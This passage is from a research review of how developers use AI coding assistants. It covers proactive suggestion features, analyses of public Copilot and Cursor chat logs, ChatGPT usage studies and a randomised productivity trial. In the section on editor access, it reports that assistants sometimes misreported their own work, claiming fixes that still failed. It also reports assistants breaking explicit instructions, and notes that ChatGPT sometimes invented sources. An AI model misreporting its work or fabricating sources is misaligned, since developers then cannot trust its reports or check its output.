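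One interviewee preferred asking colleagues to asking AI because their answers did not need checking, and inaccurate answers were the most common complaint about AI. Five interviewees went to a colleague first with questions about the company's own systems. The researchers watched one developer who had to make input fields on a web page safe. He first asked ChatGPT about HTML injection, an attack in which someone types code into a field to make the page run it. Once he understood the problem, he asked a colleague whether the company's library already had a safe component he could use, since ChatGPT did not have information about the library.

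Developers used AI less when they programmed in pairs. Stray and colleagues saw them ask each other first, then search the company's internal chat channels, then try Stack Overflow and Google, and turn to ChatGPT last. The company was just introducing these tools at the time. An assistant that can search a company's code would now answer some of the questions that went to colleagues.

Salomon, Koshchenko and colleagues found much the same division in a larger 2026 study, which followed 30 professional developers for 5 to 12 days and then surveyed 131 others. *How does GenAI change when and how teammates talk to each other?*, a summary of the study in the newsletter Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, reports that 51% of those surveyed now ask AI for technical help they would once have asked a person for, and that 62% found asking AI easier because they did not fear embarrassment.

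| Question | Developers who take it to this source |
|---|---|
| How to implement an algorithm | 71%, to AI |
| How to break down a task | 60%, to AI |
| What the business logic or requirements mean | 65%, to colleagues |
| How someone did something before | 50%, to colleagues |

Developers also went to colleagues for mentoring, company and several points of view, since AI tends to return one merged answer. The benefit to the colleagues is less certain. Only 28% of those surveyed agreed that interruptions had fallen, while 32% disagreed and the rest were neutral. But developers whose teams had built AI fully into their work were more likely to report fewer interruptions.

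People may get out of the habit of asking colleagues for help, even when colleagues would be the better source. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) reports an experiment in which workers in various jobs read short descriptions of work situations, with or without AI, and rated how likely they would be to ask a colleague for help. They said they were less likely to ask when the situation included AI, and one participant thought AI would give better ideas than coworkers. The exception was checking a finished project, where AI made no significant difference and participants valued a colleague who had been through the same work. The situations were imagined, so their answers show only what people intended to do. The SAP developers' ratings suggest that people can turn to AI first and still think their colleagues' help is better.

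## A JetBrains assistant that offers help without being asked

More than three quarters of the IBM participants thought the Programmer's Assistant would be more useful if it volunteered suggestions, but they couldn't try this. In May and June 2025, researchers tested the idea with professional developers doing their normal work in Fleet, a JetBrains editor. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

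A proactive tool offers help without being asked, while an on-demand tool helps only when the developer asks. Inline suggestions have always been proactive. Chat has mostly been on-demand, so the developer has to realise that a question is worth asking, put it into words and often supply the code. Agents are usually on-demand too, because someone has to give them a task, even if they then complete it alone.

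### What triggers an offer

The new feature, called ProAIDE, was part of Fleet's AI chat. It only suggested improvements to code quality, such as removing repetition or handling errors. Three events could trigger an offer:

- **A vague request.** Developers could select code in Fleet and type an instruction for the AI to edit it. GPT-4o checked every instruction of at least 15 characters, and an offer followed if it judged the instruction too vague ("make this better") or found that details were missing, such as the text of an error.
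- **A declined edit.** The developer had asked the AI to edit some code and then rejected the result.
- **A commit.** The developer had just saved a finished set of changes to the project's history.

A small banner appeared near the cursor after a vague request or a declined edit. After a commit, a notification in the top right corner had a button labelled "Review Changes with AI". The developer could click the offer, close it or ignore it.

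Clicking opened the chat panel and started a new conversation. The model received the relevant code, any problems found by the editor's own checks, and either the developer's original instruction or, after a commit, the changed lines. Each suggestion had a title, a short reason and some code. If the developer pressed "Apply", the change appeared in the file alongside the old code, and the developer could accept or reject each part.

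Seven JetBrains developers had tried an early prototype and found it intrusive that the chat panel opened by itself. They also said they often turned down suggestions because they were moving on to something else, not because the suggestions were bad. One separated writing code from improving it, and wanted reviews to wait until the code felt ready. In response, the researchers added the small pop-ups and the commit trigger.

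### Which offers developers opened

*Proactive AI in IDEs*, Kuo's (2025) master's thesis on the same study, counts 18 participants, while the paper counts 15. Eighteen people used the feature, but only 15 completed the required five days and the surveys, so the usage logs cover 18 machines and the ratings cover 15 people. All of them already used Fleet and AI tools regularly. They worked on their own projects, using 12 programming languages in total, and could choose a $150 gift card or a JetBrains subscription as payment.

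Fleet made 229 offers during the study, or about 13 per machine. Participants opened just under half of them:

| Trigger | Offers | Opened | Closed or ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit | 155 | 52% | 48% |
| Vague request | 35 | 46% | 54% |
| Declined edit | 39 | 31% | 69% |

Kuo and colleagues conclude that timing matters most. Developers who have just committed code have finished a piece of work and are ready to look at it critically. One participant described being "still in the mindset of wanting to submit good code". Developers who have just declined an edit are still in the middle of something, and another participant said that offers of help at that point felt like advertising.

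The evidence that a declined edit is a bad time to offer help is stronger than the evidence that a commit is the best time. The gap between the two (52% after commits, 31% after declined edits) is probably too large to be chance, although the researchers don't report a test, and repeated offers to the same person aren't independent evidence. The six-point gap between commits and vague requests could easily be chance, with only 35 offers in the smaller group.

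The poor result after declined edits may have a cause other than timing. A developer who has just rejected the AI's work has reason to doubt that more of it will help. Kuo notes that many of these dismissals happened while the developer already had a chat going.

The opening rates stayed steady over the five days, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign that the interest was more than novelty. But the number of active machines fell from 18 on the first day to 8 on the fifth, and people who found the offers annoying may have been among those who dropped out. Eight people did keep using the feature after the required period.

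### Other moments for an offer

*Assistance or Disruption?* (Pu, Lazaro and colleagues, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment that tested more triggers for unprompted help. Eighteen people each programmed with three versions of an assistant. One only answered requests, another also sent messages and edited code on its own initiative, and the third added a cursor that showed where it was working, as well as conversations attached to particular lines of code.

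The two proactive versions acted without being asked 398 times. Participants engaged with 53% of these actions, ignored 35% and found 12% disruptive. They engaged with 67% of the help offered after they ran their program. Debugging accounted for about a quarter of all interactions with the assistant but only 4 disruptions, compared with 18 while people were writing planned code. A person whose test has just failed wants to know why, and the error message gives the model specific information to work with.

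Long pauses worked badly as a trigger, because people who stopped typing were usually thinking. Comments in the code produced a lot of engagement, but also false alarms, since some people write comments as notes to themselves. When participants finished a block of code, the assistant often just acknowledged it and asked whether they needed anything else. Participants ignored about half of those messages.

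### Faster reading without faster work

In Fleet, participants took an average of 45.4 seconds to accept or copy a suggestion when the assistant began the conversation by offering help, compared with 101.4 seconds when they began it themselves. Kuo and colleagues call the proactive suggestions substantially easier to interpret.

That is only one possible explanation. Most of the proactive suggestions were ready-made changes that participants could apply with a click. Example snippets, which participants would have to adapt, made up 42% of the suggestions they had asked for and 15% of the proactive ones. People may also save their harder questions for when they ask for help themselves, and a quick decision can mean less checking. The timing covers only suggestions that participants accepted or copied.

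The reported significance level (p = 0.0016) isn't reliable either. The researchers used a test for matched pairs, but the 33 proactive and 50 on-demand conversations were not matched. They randomly picked 33 of the 50 on-demand conversations to make the groups equal in size. The gap is large enough that it is probably real, but we can't use the p-value to judge how sure to be.

Pu and colleagues found a similar difference. Participants spent an average of 34.5 seconds interpreting each response from the on-demand version and about 19 seconds with either proactive version. But task times did not differ significantly between the versions, averaging 16 minutes 46 seconds.

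### How developers rated the offers

Of the 15 survey participants in the Fleet study, 10 said the suggestions helped them finish tasks more quickly, and nine said tasks became easier. Only four considered the suggestions reliable, and seven felt comfortable accepting them. A suggestion can be worth reading even if it is often wrong. One participant learned from the assistant that loading a file could cause an error, which they had missed while following a library's guide. But some reviews after commits only summarised the changes, and one participant had to undo a suggestion that messed up the file when applied, then paste the code in by hand.

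Participants disagreed about how intrusive the offers were. One wanted a review after every commit without having to click, while another found it annoying to keep closing the pop-up. Pu and colleagues asked their participants to rate disruption on a scale from 1 to 7. The ratings were 1.56 for the on-demand assistant, 4.61 for the proactive one and 3.78 for the proactive one with a visible cursor. The difference between the two proactive versions was not significant, so the cursor may not have helped.

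The Fleet feature scored 72.8 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-statement questionnaire on which an average product scores about 68. With 15 participants, the uncertainty range is 64 to 82, which includes the average. *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (2026) points out that researchers have validated this scale only for systems that wait for the user. Its statements don't cover whether an offer came at a good time or whether users felt in control, which is what one would most want to know about an assistant that interrupts. Kuo and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have been rating Fleet's AI assistant as a whole rather than the feature alone.

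JetBrains stopped offering Fleet for download in December 2025 because maintaining two overlapping families of editors was not worthwhile, according to *The Future of Fleet* (2025). By May 2026 it had turned Fleet into Air, an environment for working with agents. The decision is not evidence for or against the proactive feature.

### Chen and colleagues' experiment in a web editor

An earlier experiment measured how much people got done with proactive help. In *Need Help?*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave 65 students programming tasks in the web editor built by Mozannar and colleagues. Each student worked for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with a proactive one, both running on GPT-4o.

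The proactive assistant waited until the student had stopped typing for five seconds, and then showed up to three suggestions in the chat panel, at most once every 20 seconds. If the student ran code that failed, it responded immediately. Each suggestion took up one line, such as a possible bug fix or a new feature, and the student could expand it to see the code. The researchers tested three variants:

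| Variant | Gain in test cases passed over ordinary chat | Students who preferred it to ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only | 18% | 90% |
| Suggestions with a preview of the change in the file | 12.1% | 80% |
| Persistent: five suggestions at a time, as little as 5 seconds apart | 11.6% | 47% |

All three gains were significant. Students also wrote tests more often with proactive help, in 33.3% of the system-building tasks with it and 13.3% without it. This may be partly because suggestions to write tests reminded them to do it.

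Students got more done with the persistent variant than with ordinary chat, but more than half preferred ordinary chat, and several called the suggestions distracting or annoying. The likely cause is how often the suggestions appeared, though Chen and colleagues also changed the number of suggestions and removed some of the prompt's instructions.

The main weakness of the comparison is that the proactive assistant could see the student's code and the ordinary chat assistant could not. One student called the ordinary assistant "pretty useless" because it lacked context. A chat assistant can receive the developer's code and still wait for a question, as GILT does, so some or all of the gain might come from access to the code rather than from taking the initiative. Pu and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of initiative by comparing their assistant with a version without the proactive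 behaviour, and they found no gain in speed. Their participants solved 50 of the 54 tasks, which left almost no room for a difference in completion.

### CodingGenie and the cost of guessing

Several of the same researchers then built the idea into VS Code. *CodingGenie* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a free tool that shows three suggestions at a time in the chat panel of an existing extension. The tool sends the model the 500 characters before and after the cursor and the earlier chat messages. Developers can also describe their task and choose which kinds of suggestion they want, such as bug fixes or explanations.

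Zhao and colleagues tried the tool on three example cases, without user testing, and counted how many of its three suggestions in each case fitted the goal. For a hobby project, a calculator, all three did. For a work assignment to make a benchmark run faster, none did at first, because the code around the cursor didn't show that speed was the goal. All three did once the researchers pasted in the assignment. For a school exercise, one suggestion was suitable at first, and all three were after the researchers limited suggestions to types that help a student learn.

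Proactive help also costs money when nobody uses it. Zhao and colleagues estimate that, at January 2025 prices, one round of suggestions cost about ten times as much as one inline completion. Showing suggestions a tenth as often as completions would roughly double the bill, and showing them every time would make it about eleven times as high. Fleet avoided most of this cost by generating suggestions only after a click.

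### What developers asked for in interviews

*Bridging Developer Needs and Feasible Features for AI Assistants in IDEs* (Sergeyuk, Koshchenko and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 35 professionals, mostly senior developers. Fifteen used AI assistants, 12 had stopped and 8 had never started, but all three groups wanted assistants that look for problems on their own. One user imagined being told, "Did you realize you just created an out-of-bounds condition?" That is an attempt to read past the end of a list, a mistake that is easy to miss but can be described in one line.

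They also wanted assistants to take the whole project into account, and to help with testing, documentation and finding their way around a codebase. Those who had stopped using AI complained of slow responses and outdated information, though some had stopped only because their company or country restricted it. People who had never used AI worried more about losing their own skills. Interviewees also wanted to adjust how the assistant behaved and did not want it to interrupt them, which limits how proactive it can be.

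In a later version of the paper, the researchers asked 102 JetBrains employees to bet on whether 12 of the features people had wanted would be released. The employees' bets put the chance of each proactive feature at 33% or less, and four expert judges decided in July 2025 that none of them had been released in any tool. The bets were right, although Sergeyuk and colleagues say that the employees underestimated these features. The judges' verdict depends on how proactive help is defined, since Kuo's thesis counts the Cursor editor's predictions of the next edit as a form of it.

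### On-demand or proactive

The best argument for proactive help is that developers can't ask about a problem they haven't noticed. Even when they notice a problem, some can't put it into a question. Students in the GILT study often lacked the right words, and one of Chen and colleagues' participants did not know what to ask the ordinary chat assistant.

The best argument for waiting until the developer asks is that a question includes what the developer wants, which is often missing from the code. Waiting also avoids distracting developers who don't need help, and it lets people work things out themselves. Half of Pu and colleagues' participants came to rely on the assistant and mostly watched and reviewed its work, and some worried that they no longer understood the code. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, people without an assistant made more errors and learned more. An assistant that steps in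 at every error might reduce that learning, although nobody in that trial had proactive help.

Proactive and on-demand assistants may also suit different kinds of help. Students in Chen and colleagues' study pressed "accept" on 69 proactive suggestions. Of these, 18 were ideas for new functions and 18 pointed out hidden bugs, but only one explained existing code and one pointed to documentation. Yet explaining code was the most common use of IBM's on-demand assistant. The comparison is rough, because students could read a suggestion without accepting it, and the paper doesn't report how many of each type they saw. Still, it seems plausible that developers would welcome an unexpected bug warning more than an unexpected explanation.

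Proactive help keeps most of the advantages of on-demand help if it appears as a one-line offer after a commit or a failed test and does nothing until the developer clicks on it. The evidence supports this design better than one in which the assistant talks or edits whenever it has a suggestion. Several of Chen and colleagues' participants also asked for a way to turn proactive help off or change how often it appears, which the experiment did not allow.

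## What developers ask for in 11,579 chat sessions

In most of the studies so far, researchers chose the tasks or built the assistant. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what developers type when they choose their own work. It analyses 74,998 messages that 899 developers sent to GitHub Copilot or Cursor, a code editor built around an AI assistant, while working on 1,300 projects. These assistants can search a project, edit several files and run commands, so "chat" here covers more than it did in the IBM prototype.

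### How the chats became public

Chats with a coding assistant are normally private, but these became public through SpecStory, an add-on for VS Code and Cursor. According to SpecStory's *Install our extensions*, the add-on automatically saves Copilot chats in a folder inside the project. SpecStory also says developers can commit these files alongside the code they explain. Chats committed to a public GitHub project become public.

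On March 4, 2026, Tang and colleagues searched GitHub for the folder's standard name and found sessions going back to September 2024. GitHub returns at most 1,000 results per search, so they split the search by the date at the start of each file name.

The researchers left out 1,705 sessions with command-line agents, mostly Claude Code. The logs of those sessions mix what people typed with tool output, and the researchers saw handing a large task to such an agent as a different way of working. From the other sessions, they kept only the developers' messages and dropped 1,233 with no recoverable meaning, such as accidental keystrokes.

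### Twenty labels for what a message does

The researchers labelled each message by what the developer was doing with it, not by topic. Asking for a red button and asking for a faster database query both count as requests to change code. Three researchers drafted the labels while discussing 300 messages. A model then applied the draft to every message, and the researchers read samples from each label to see where the definitions failed. Over four rounds they added or substantially revised nine labels, then five, then one, then none, which left 20 labels in seven groups.

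Thirty percent of messages had more than one label. For example, "@config.yaml — set up the database connection" both points the assistant to a file and asks for code.

GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned the final labels. It received each message together with the developer's previous message and the assistant's latest reply, because a message like "still stuck" means little without them. To check the labels, two researchers independently labelled 400 messages, 20 for each label, and settled disagreements by discussion.

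Measured against the two researchers' labels, the model scored an F1 of 0.802. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that were right (77%) with the share of the right labels it found (85%). The researchers averaged these figures over the 20 labels, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. The model is accurate enough to rank the large groups, but not to separate labels that are a point apart. The two researchers agreed only reasonably well before their discussion (a kappa of 0.669, where 0 is chance agreement), so some of the model's errors are probably judgement calls.

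### What the messages asked for

| Kind of message | Share of messages | A real example |
|---|---|---|
| Writing or changing code | 34.53% | "Can we convert back to cmdliner?" |
| Reporting a failure | 24.00% | "table doesn't update until I refresh" |
| Asking a question | 19.17% | "How does the system determine the icon's latitude and longitude?" |
| Requesting a workflow action | 16.48% | "Write down the changes in PROGRESS.md for me to track" |
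| Supplying context or rules | 14.08% | "only analyze; do not modify the code" |
| Controlling the pace | 11.47% | "continue" |
| Asking for a check | 3.99% | "Make sure the modal is rendered properly on mobile" |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some messages have several labels. The mix was similar in web and Python projects, with no group differing by more than 8.5 percentage points.

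The first message in the table asks to go back to cmdliner, a library the project had used before. The developer could hardly have specified that at the start, because the wish came from seeing the alternative. Requests to adjust existing code made up 24.84% of all messages. Another 7.21% redirected the assistant when its code ran but did the wrong thing, as in "Nope, still gray." Only 5.86% asked for something new. Tang and colleagues call this pattern progressive specification, in which developers work out what they want by reacting to what they get.

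New code may be a larger use than its 5.86% share of messages suggests, because one message can produce most of a program and the next twenty may only adjust it. Developers asked for something new in 15.89% of the messages that opened a session. Schulz's *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary on Cursor's website of a study by an outside economist, reports a much higher figure, with about 61% of conversation-starting requests being for implementation. That study sorted requests into only three kinds (implementing, explaining and planning), so "implementing" probably includes changes to existing code.

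In 14.77% of messages, developers described a symptom, such as a table that didn't update, and left the assistant to find the cause. Another 8.84% were pasted error logs, and 3.76% reported that a fix had not worked, often in two or three words. Tang and colleagues interpret these terse reports as low-effort first attempts. In their view, if the assistant finds the fault, the developer has avoided diagnosing it, and if not, they can add detail. The combined 24% for symptoms and error logs probably overstates how much developers want help with their own bugs, since many of the failures must have been in code that the assistant had just written, and a better model would cause fewer of them.

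Developers mostly asked how the system behaved. The question about the icon's latitude and longitude, for example, mentions no file or function. Questions about particular code, such as "what is calling combinedUrlActions?", were comparatively rare. GILT's users, by contrast, selected a few unfamiliar lines and asked about those. Questions about the project made up 8.19% of messages, and requests for planning or design advice made up 7.81%. General technical questions, which people can just as well type into a search engine, made up only 3.56%. Answers about behaviour also make it easier for developers to rely on the assistant instead of understanding the code themselves, as happened with GILT.

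Workflow actions include running commands (10.50%), such as starting a server or installing a package, and writing documents (6.85%). One developer asked the assistant to record its changes in PROGRESS.md. Tang and colleagues think people ask for such records because the chat has become too long and dense to inspect. Some documents were for the assistant itself. For example, a developer asked for a prompt that would carry the remaining steps into the next chat, which gets around the limited context window.

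In about 6% of messages, developers set limits on the assistant ("Only analyze; do not modify the code") or removed them ("you decide"). An instruction not to modify the code makes sense only when the assistant can change files on its own. In another 8.46% of messages, developers supplied facts, for example that they had just added something to a file by hand.

Few messages asked the assistant to check code. Developers may have done most of the checking themselves by running the program, which leaves no chat message, or they may not have checked much. When a developer asks the assistant to make sure that a modal (a window that opens on top of a page) looks right on a phone, the assistant may be judging code it wrote itself, as Socrates did with its unit test.

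### Comparing two sessions

The median session had three messages, and the longest had 156. Tang and colleagues set aside the 6,715 sessions with three messages or fewer, which more often contained one-off tasks, and looked for recurring patterns in the other 4,864.

To do this they needed a number for how different two sessions are. They wrote each session as a sequence of labels and calculated the cheapest way to turn one sequence into the other, much as a spell-checker compares a typo with a word. Adding or removing a message costs 1. Replacing a label costs 0.5 if the new label belongs to the same group and 1 if it belongs to another group. Here are two invented sessions:

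| Message | Session A | Session B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Add a login page" (new implementation) | "Add a search box" (new implementation) | 0 |
| 2 | "The button does nothing" (symptom) | A pasted error log (log paste) | 0.5 |
| 3 | "Still nothing" (error persistence) | "Same error" (error persistence) | 0 |
| 4 | "Works now" (confirmation) | "That fixed it" (confirmation) | 0 |
| 5 | – | "Commit it" (toolchain operation) | 1 |

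Symptoms and error logs are both failure reports, so the second row adds only 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Dividing by the length of the longer session, five messages, gives a distance of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. If session B had instead been four questions about the project, every label would have come from a different group, and the distance would have been 1. When a message has several labels, the amount added is the average over all pairs of labels.

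The two sessions count as similar although one is about logging in and the other about searching. Two sessions on the same login page could count as very different.

### Six types of session

A clustering method then picked actual sessions as the centres of groups and assigned every other session to its nearest centre. The researchers tried every number of groups from two to 20, and six fitted best:

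| Type of session | Share of longer sessions | What happens in it |
|---|---|---|
| Focused iterative refinement | 23.81% | Developers adjust code step by step; 61% of messages write or change code |
| Failure-driven debugging | 19.90% | Failure reports grow from 44% of messages early on to 60% near the end |
| Extended iterative co-development | 18.42% | Building, debugging and checking alternate over a median of 27 messages |
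| Planning and comprehension | 15.77% | Half of the messages are questions, from beginning to end |
| Toolchain-oriented operations | 12.64% | Developers have the assistant run commands, manage Git and write documents |
| Continuation-driven delegation | 9.46% | Developers give instructions at the start, then mostly tell the assistant to go on |

These types overlap. The usual measure of separation, the silhouette score, compares a session's average distance from its own group with its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are clearly separate, and a score near 0 means sessions lie on the border between groups. The six groups scored 0.07. A session would get that score if, for example, its average distance was 0.65 from its own group and 0.70 from the nearest other group. Tang and colleagues therefore treat the types as descriptions of common patterns,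 and a different choice of costs could have produced other types.

The group of long sessions may partly result from the distance measure. A session of 27 messages is always at least 0.74 from a session of seven, because the method has to add or remove 20 messages to match them. Long sessions would therefore tend to be grouped together even if they had little else in common.

The researchers also compared the end of each session with the start of the next one in the same project. Developers often resumed the same kind of work, but they almost never opened with a confirmation and rarely with a complaint that a fix had failed. Tang and colleagues infer that people start a new chat more to clear the old conversation than to change tasks.

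### Demand without satisfaction

The 74,998 messages have no ratings, so they show what developers wanted but not whether they were satisfied with the answers. A type of request could be common because assistants handle it well and developers come back for more, or because assistants handle it badly and developers have to ask again. For example, "still stuck" counts as demand for debugging even though it is a complaint. Only 2.65% of messages confirmed that something had worked, but satisfied developers usually carry on without saying so. The logs also don't consistently record clicks to accept or reject code.

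Ratings would not have helped much if Google's experience is typical. Nam, who led the GILT study, and two colleagues examined nine weeks of chats by 372 Google developers in 2025. Their paper, *Reading Between the Lines*, has the same title as the earlier Copilot study of 21 people, which is a different paper. Developers clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. A model classified the tone of their messages as negative in about 7% of all turns and positive in 1%, and its labels matched those of human readers in 75% of a sample. Satisfied developers seldom comment, so the higher negative share doesn't show that developers were mostly unhappy.

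*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a follow-up study by Tang's team, used a model to find the places where developers visibly pushed back. Editor sessions had about 13 such episodes per 100 developer messages. In 32% of them the assistant had broken an explicit instruction, in 28% it had misread what the developer meant, and in 23% the code was faulty (an episode can have more than one label). The overall rate of pushback fell between February 2025 and April 2026. These counts leave out cases where developers fixed the code without commenting, which is easy to do in an editor, so faulty code is probably more common than the 23% figure suggests.

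The sample is also narrow. Of the projects, 67.3% had a single contributor, and the median project had 15 commits over four active days. People working alone on something new have little older code written by other people to understand and no colleagues' changes to review. Developers who install an add-on to save their chats and then publish them are probably also more enthusiastic about AI than most.

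*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers command-line sessions, which Tang and colleagues left out. It analyses almost 18,000 sessions by developers who had agreed to public logging. The most common specific request was to understand existing code or behaviour (18.2% of messages), ahead of Git operations (12.6%), new code (12.1%) and debugging (12.1%), though 31.5% fell under "other". In a quarter of sessions, people wrote all of the code they committed and used the agent for tasks such as comprehension and debugging.

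The mix of requests is also changing as models improve. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work* (Melas-Kyriazi), published by the company that sells Cursor, reports data from 500 companies that used the editor between July 2025 and March 2026. Requests for documentation grew by 62%, architecture by 52%, code review by 51% and learning by 50%, while requests about the look of an interface grew by 15%. Messages per user grew by 44% over the same period. If the two sets of figures are comparable, learning kept roughly the same share of all requests, documentation gained a little, and interface work lost about a fifth of its share.

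### Engineers using ChatGPT outside the editor

Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Code Generation*, collected opinions as well as chats. They followed 24 professionals at ten European companies who used ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, in a browser for five working days between March and July 2023. The group included developers, testers, product managers and a cloud architect. Participants handed over their chat logs, which the researchers divided into 180 dialogues about software engineering, and filled in a survey at the end.

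| Purpose | Share of dialogues | Participants who did this at least once | Average number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert consultation: advice on a problem | 62.2% | 22 | 2.5 |
| Artifact manipulation: producing or changing something, such as code | 31.7% | 17 | 3.1 |
| Training: learning about a subject | 6.1% | 5 | 4.0 |

In consultation, participants usually asked a quick question, such as "What is a good data structure to use for" a given purpose, and then did the work themselves. Artifact manipulation covered code, test cases, lists of ideas and even a meeting schedule for a team of two. In one such dialogue, a participant pasted in some code with its error message, and the assistant's fix called a function that didn't exist. He pointed this out and got a corrected version. Training dialogues moved from general questions to specific ones. One person asked how to automate testing,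 then what testing frameworks were, and then how to configure JUnit, a framework for Java. About 58% of all dialogues concerned implementation and 11% testing, with the rest spread over planning, design and general matters.

Three quarters of participants found ChatGPT helpful for learning new concepts, and half found it helpful for reducing repetitive tasks. Most did not find it helpful for staying focused or starting discussions with teammates. Participants rated the whole week rather than individual dialogues, so the researchers could only compare people by how they had mainly used ChatGPT.

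Khojah and colleagues found that context affected usefulness more than phrasing did. Some participants typed keywords, as in "align text left blender python", and found ChatGPT as useful as did those who wrote full sentences, although full sentences got more accurate answers. People who wanted ChatGPT to change something had to paste it in, which often made the answer more useful. Those who asked for something new rarely described their requirements well enough. Some left out details because they didn't know which ones mattered, and others because their company forbade sharing them. Several gave up soon after telling ChatGPT that its answer didn't fit.

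Expectations also affected how participants used ChatGPT. Some newcomers tested it with questions they could already answer, found a mistake and lost interest. Participants who expected errors kept to the tasks it was good at.

About two thirds of participants placed moderate or high trust in the answers, and nobody trusted them completely. The main reason for low trust was that ChatGPT could not reliably supply sources and sometimes invented them. Participants who generated code or other artifacts tended to trust it less than those who used it for brainstorming, possibly because mistakes are obvious when code doesn't compile. Those who used it for training trusted it a lot and seemed untroubled by missing sources. That is a little worrying, since people new to a subject are the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

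### What access to the project adds

The studies of everyday use seem to disagree about how often developers want code and how often they want explanations, partly because they count different things:

| | Setting | What the percentages count | Asked for code or another product | Asked for understanding or advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Copilot and Cursor in the editor, 2024–2026 | Messages | 34.5% | 19.2% |
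| Baumann and colleagues | Mostly command-line agents, 2026 | Messages | 12.1% (new code only) | 18.2% (existing code only) |
| Khojah and colleagues | ChatGPT in a browser, 2023 | Dialogues | 31.7% | 68.3% |
| Weisz and colleagues | IBM's assistant in the editor, 2024 | People who did it in the past two weeks | 55.6% | 71.9% (explaining code) |

The 71.9% is a share of respondents, so an IBM developer who asked for one explanation and fifty changes in a fortnight would count fully towards it, but would barely affect a share of messages. Weisz and colleagues also found that 39.6% of respondents had used the assistant for documentation and 35.7% for tests. *Conversational AI as a Coding Assistant* (Akhoroz and Yildirim, 2025), a survey of 143 students on a game development course, fits the pattern for chat outside the editor. Most of the students who used AI used ChatGPT, and they valued it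 more for debugging and clarifying concepts than for writing code.

Khojah and colleagues suspected that people would ask for finished code more often if the assistant was built into the editor and could see the project. The figures are consistent with that but can't confirm it, because the model, the years and the participants also changed. A company tester in 2023 and a hobbyist in 2026 would probably ask for different things even in the same chat window.

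Some of the difference follows directly from access. ChatGPT in a 2023 browser could not start a participant's server, read the result and try again, whereas Tang and colleagues' developers asked for such actions in about a tenth of their messages. They could also ask how their own system worked without pasting in the code. A third of their messages had 50 characters or fewer, which is possible because the assistant already has the conversation and can look up the code. Working out what to paste was one of the main obstacles for Khojah and colleagues' participants. Access may also help with trust, since an assistant can name the file its answer is based on and the developer can open it.

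An assistant in the editor doesn't help developers whose company forbids sharing code, because it usually sends code to an outside model too, often more than a person would paste. It also gives developers more to check. Someone who copies a function out of ChatGPT knows exactly what has changed, while the developers Tang and colleagues studied sometimes had to ask "is your task finished?" In about a fifth of the episodes where developers in an editor pushed back, the assistant had misreported its own work, for example by reporting that something was fixed when it still failed.

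## Whether developers judge their own gains correctly

Many of the favourable results so far are developers' own ratings, and measured times often did not show a matching gain. GILT's users, for example, felt less rushed than people using web search but were not significantly faster. Few of those studies asked people to estimate their gain in the same units as the measurement, so it is hard to tell whether they misjudged it. Two studies come closer to testing this. One is a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, and the other compares two years of JetBrains editor logs with a survey.

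### A coin flip for every task

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had spent five years on their project, which had more than a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed real issues, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split any that would take longer than about two hours. They forecast how long each issue would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that issue. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they chose or none. Otherwise they couldn't use any AI, including AI completion. They recorded their screens, sent the finished code through the project's usual review, and reported how long the issue had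 taken, including any fixes after review.

The developers defined the issues before random assignment, so they couldn't make AI look better by splitting one job into three. With counts of commits or lines of code, developers can still inflate the measure after assignment.

Developers did most of their work with AI in Cursor, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They used Cursor's agent in 55% of the issues where they could use AI, its chat in 48%, and AI completion in most. The trial measured the combined effect of all three, so it doesn't show how much chat contributed.

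The developers finished 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. The table shows the change in time that people expected from AI and the change that occurred:

| | Time per issue when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast beforehand | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 20% less |
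| Measured | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time. The slowdown could have been very small, but the data are hard to reconcile with the 20% time saving the developers believed they had made.

The developers were fairly good at judging time in general. Their forecasts for individual issues had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which issues would take longer. They also reported their hours accurately. On the issues with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% based on the recordings and 24% based on the developers' own reports. Their mistake was in estimating how long the same tasks would have taken without the assistant.

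### Why AI slowed these developers down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. One was that the developers knew their projects so well that they had little to gain from help. Another was that the projects were so large that the models performed poorly on them. The models also lacked unwritten knowledge, such as why an odd line has to stay for compatibility with older software. Their output was unreliable too, as developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's generations, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code.

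The fifth explanation is that developers misjudged the AI's effect and kept using it without noticing that it slowed them down. They could always leave it off, so if they had noticed, they should have stopped using it, and the average effect should have been zero at worst.

These findings are tentative because 246 issues are too few to split into many subgroups. The one developer initially known to have more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, which suggested that skill with the tool might matter a lot. A second developer later reported having had over 100 hours, and including that developer's issues reduced the apparent gain to roughly zero.

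The developers did describe AI as useful for unfamiliar work. One had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at points such as a commit) and thought the job would have taken three hours longer without AI, though this is another self-reported estimate of time saved. Another asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change and found out about an existing helper function. Both examples fit the earlier evidence that people value chat most when they don't know how to proceed.

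### Newer tools, and developers who won't work without them

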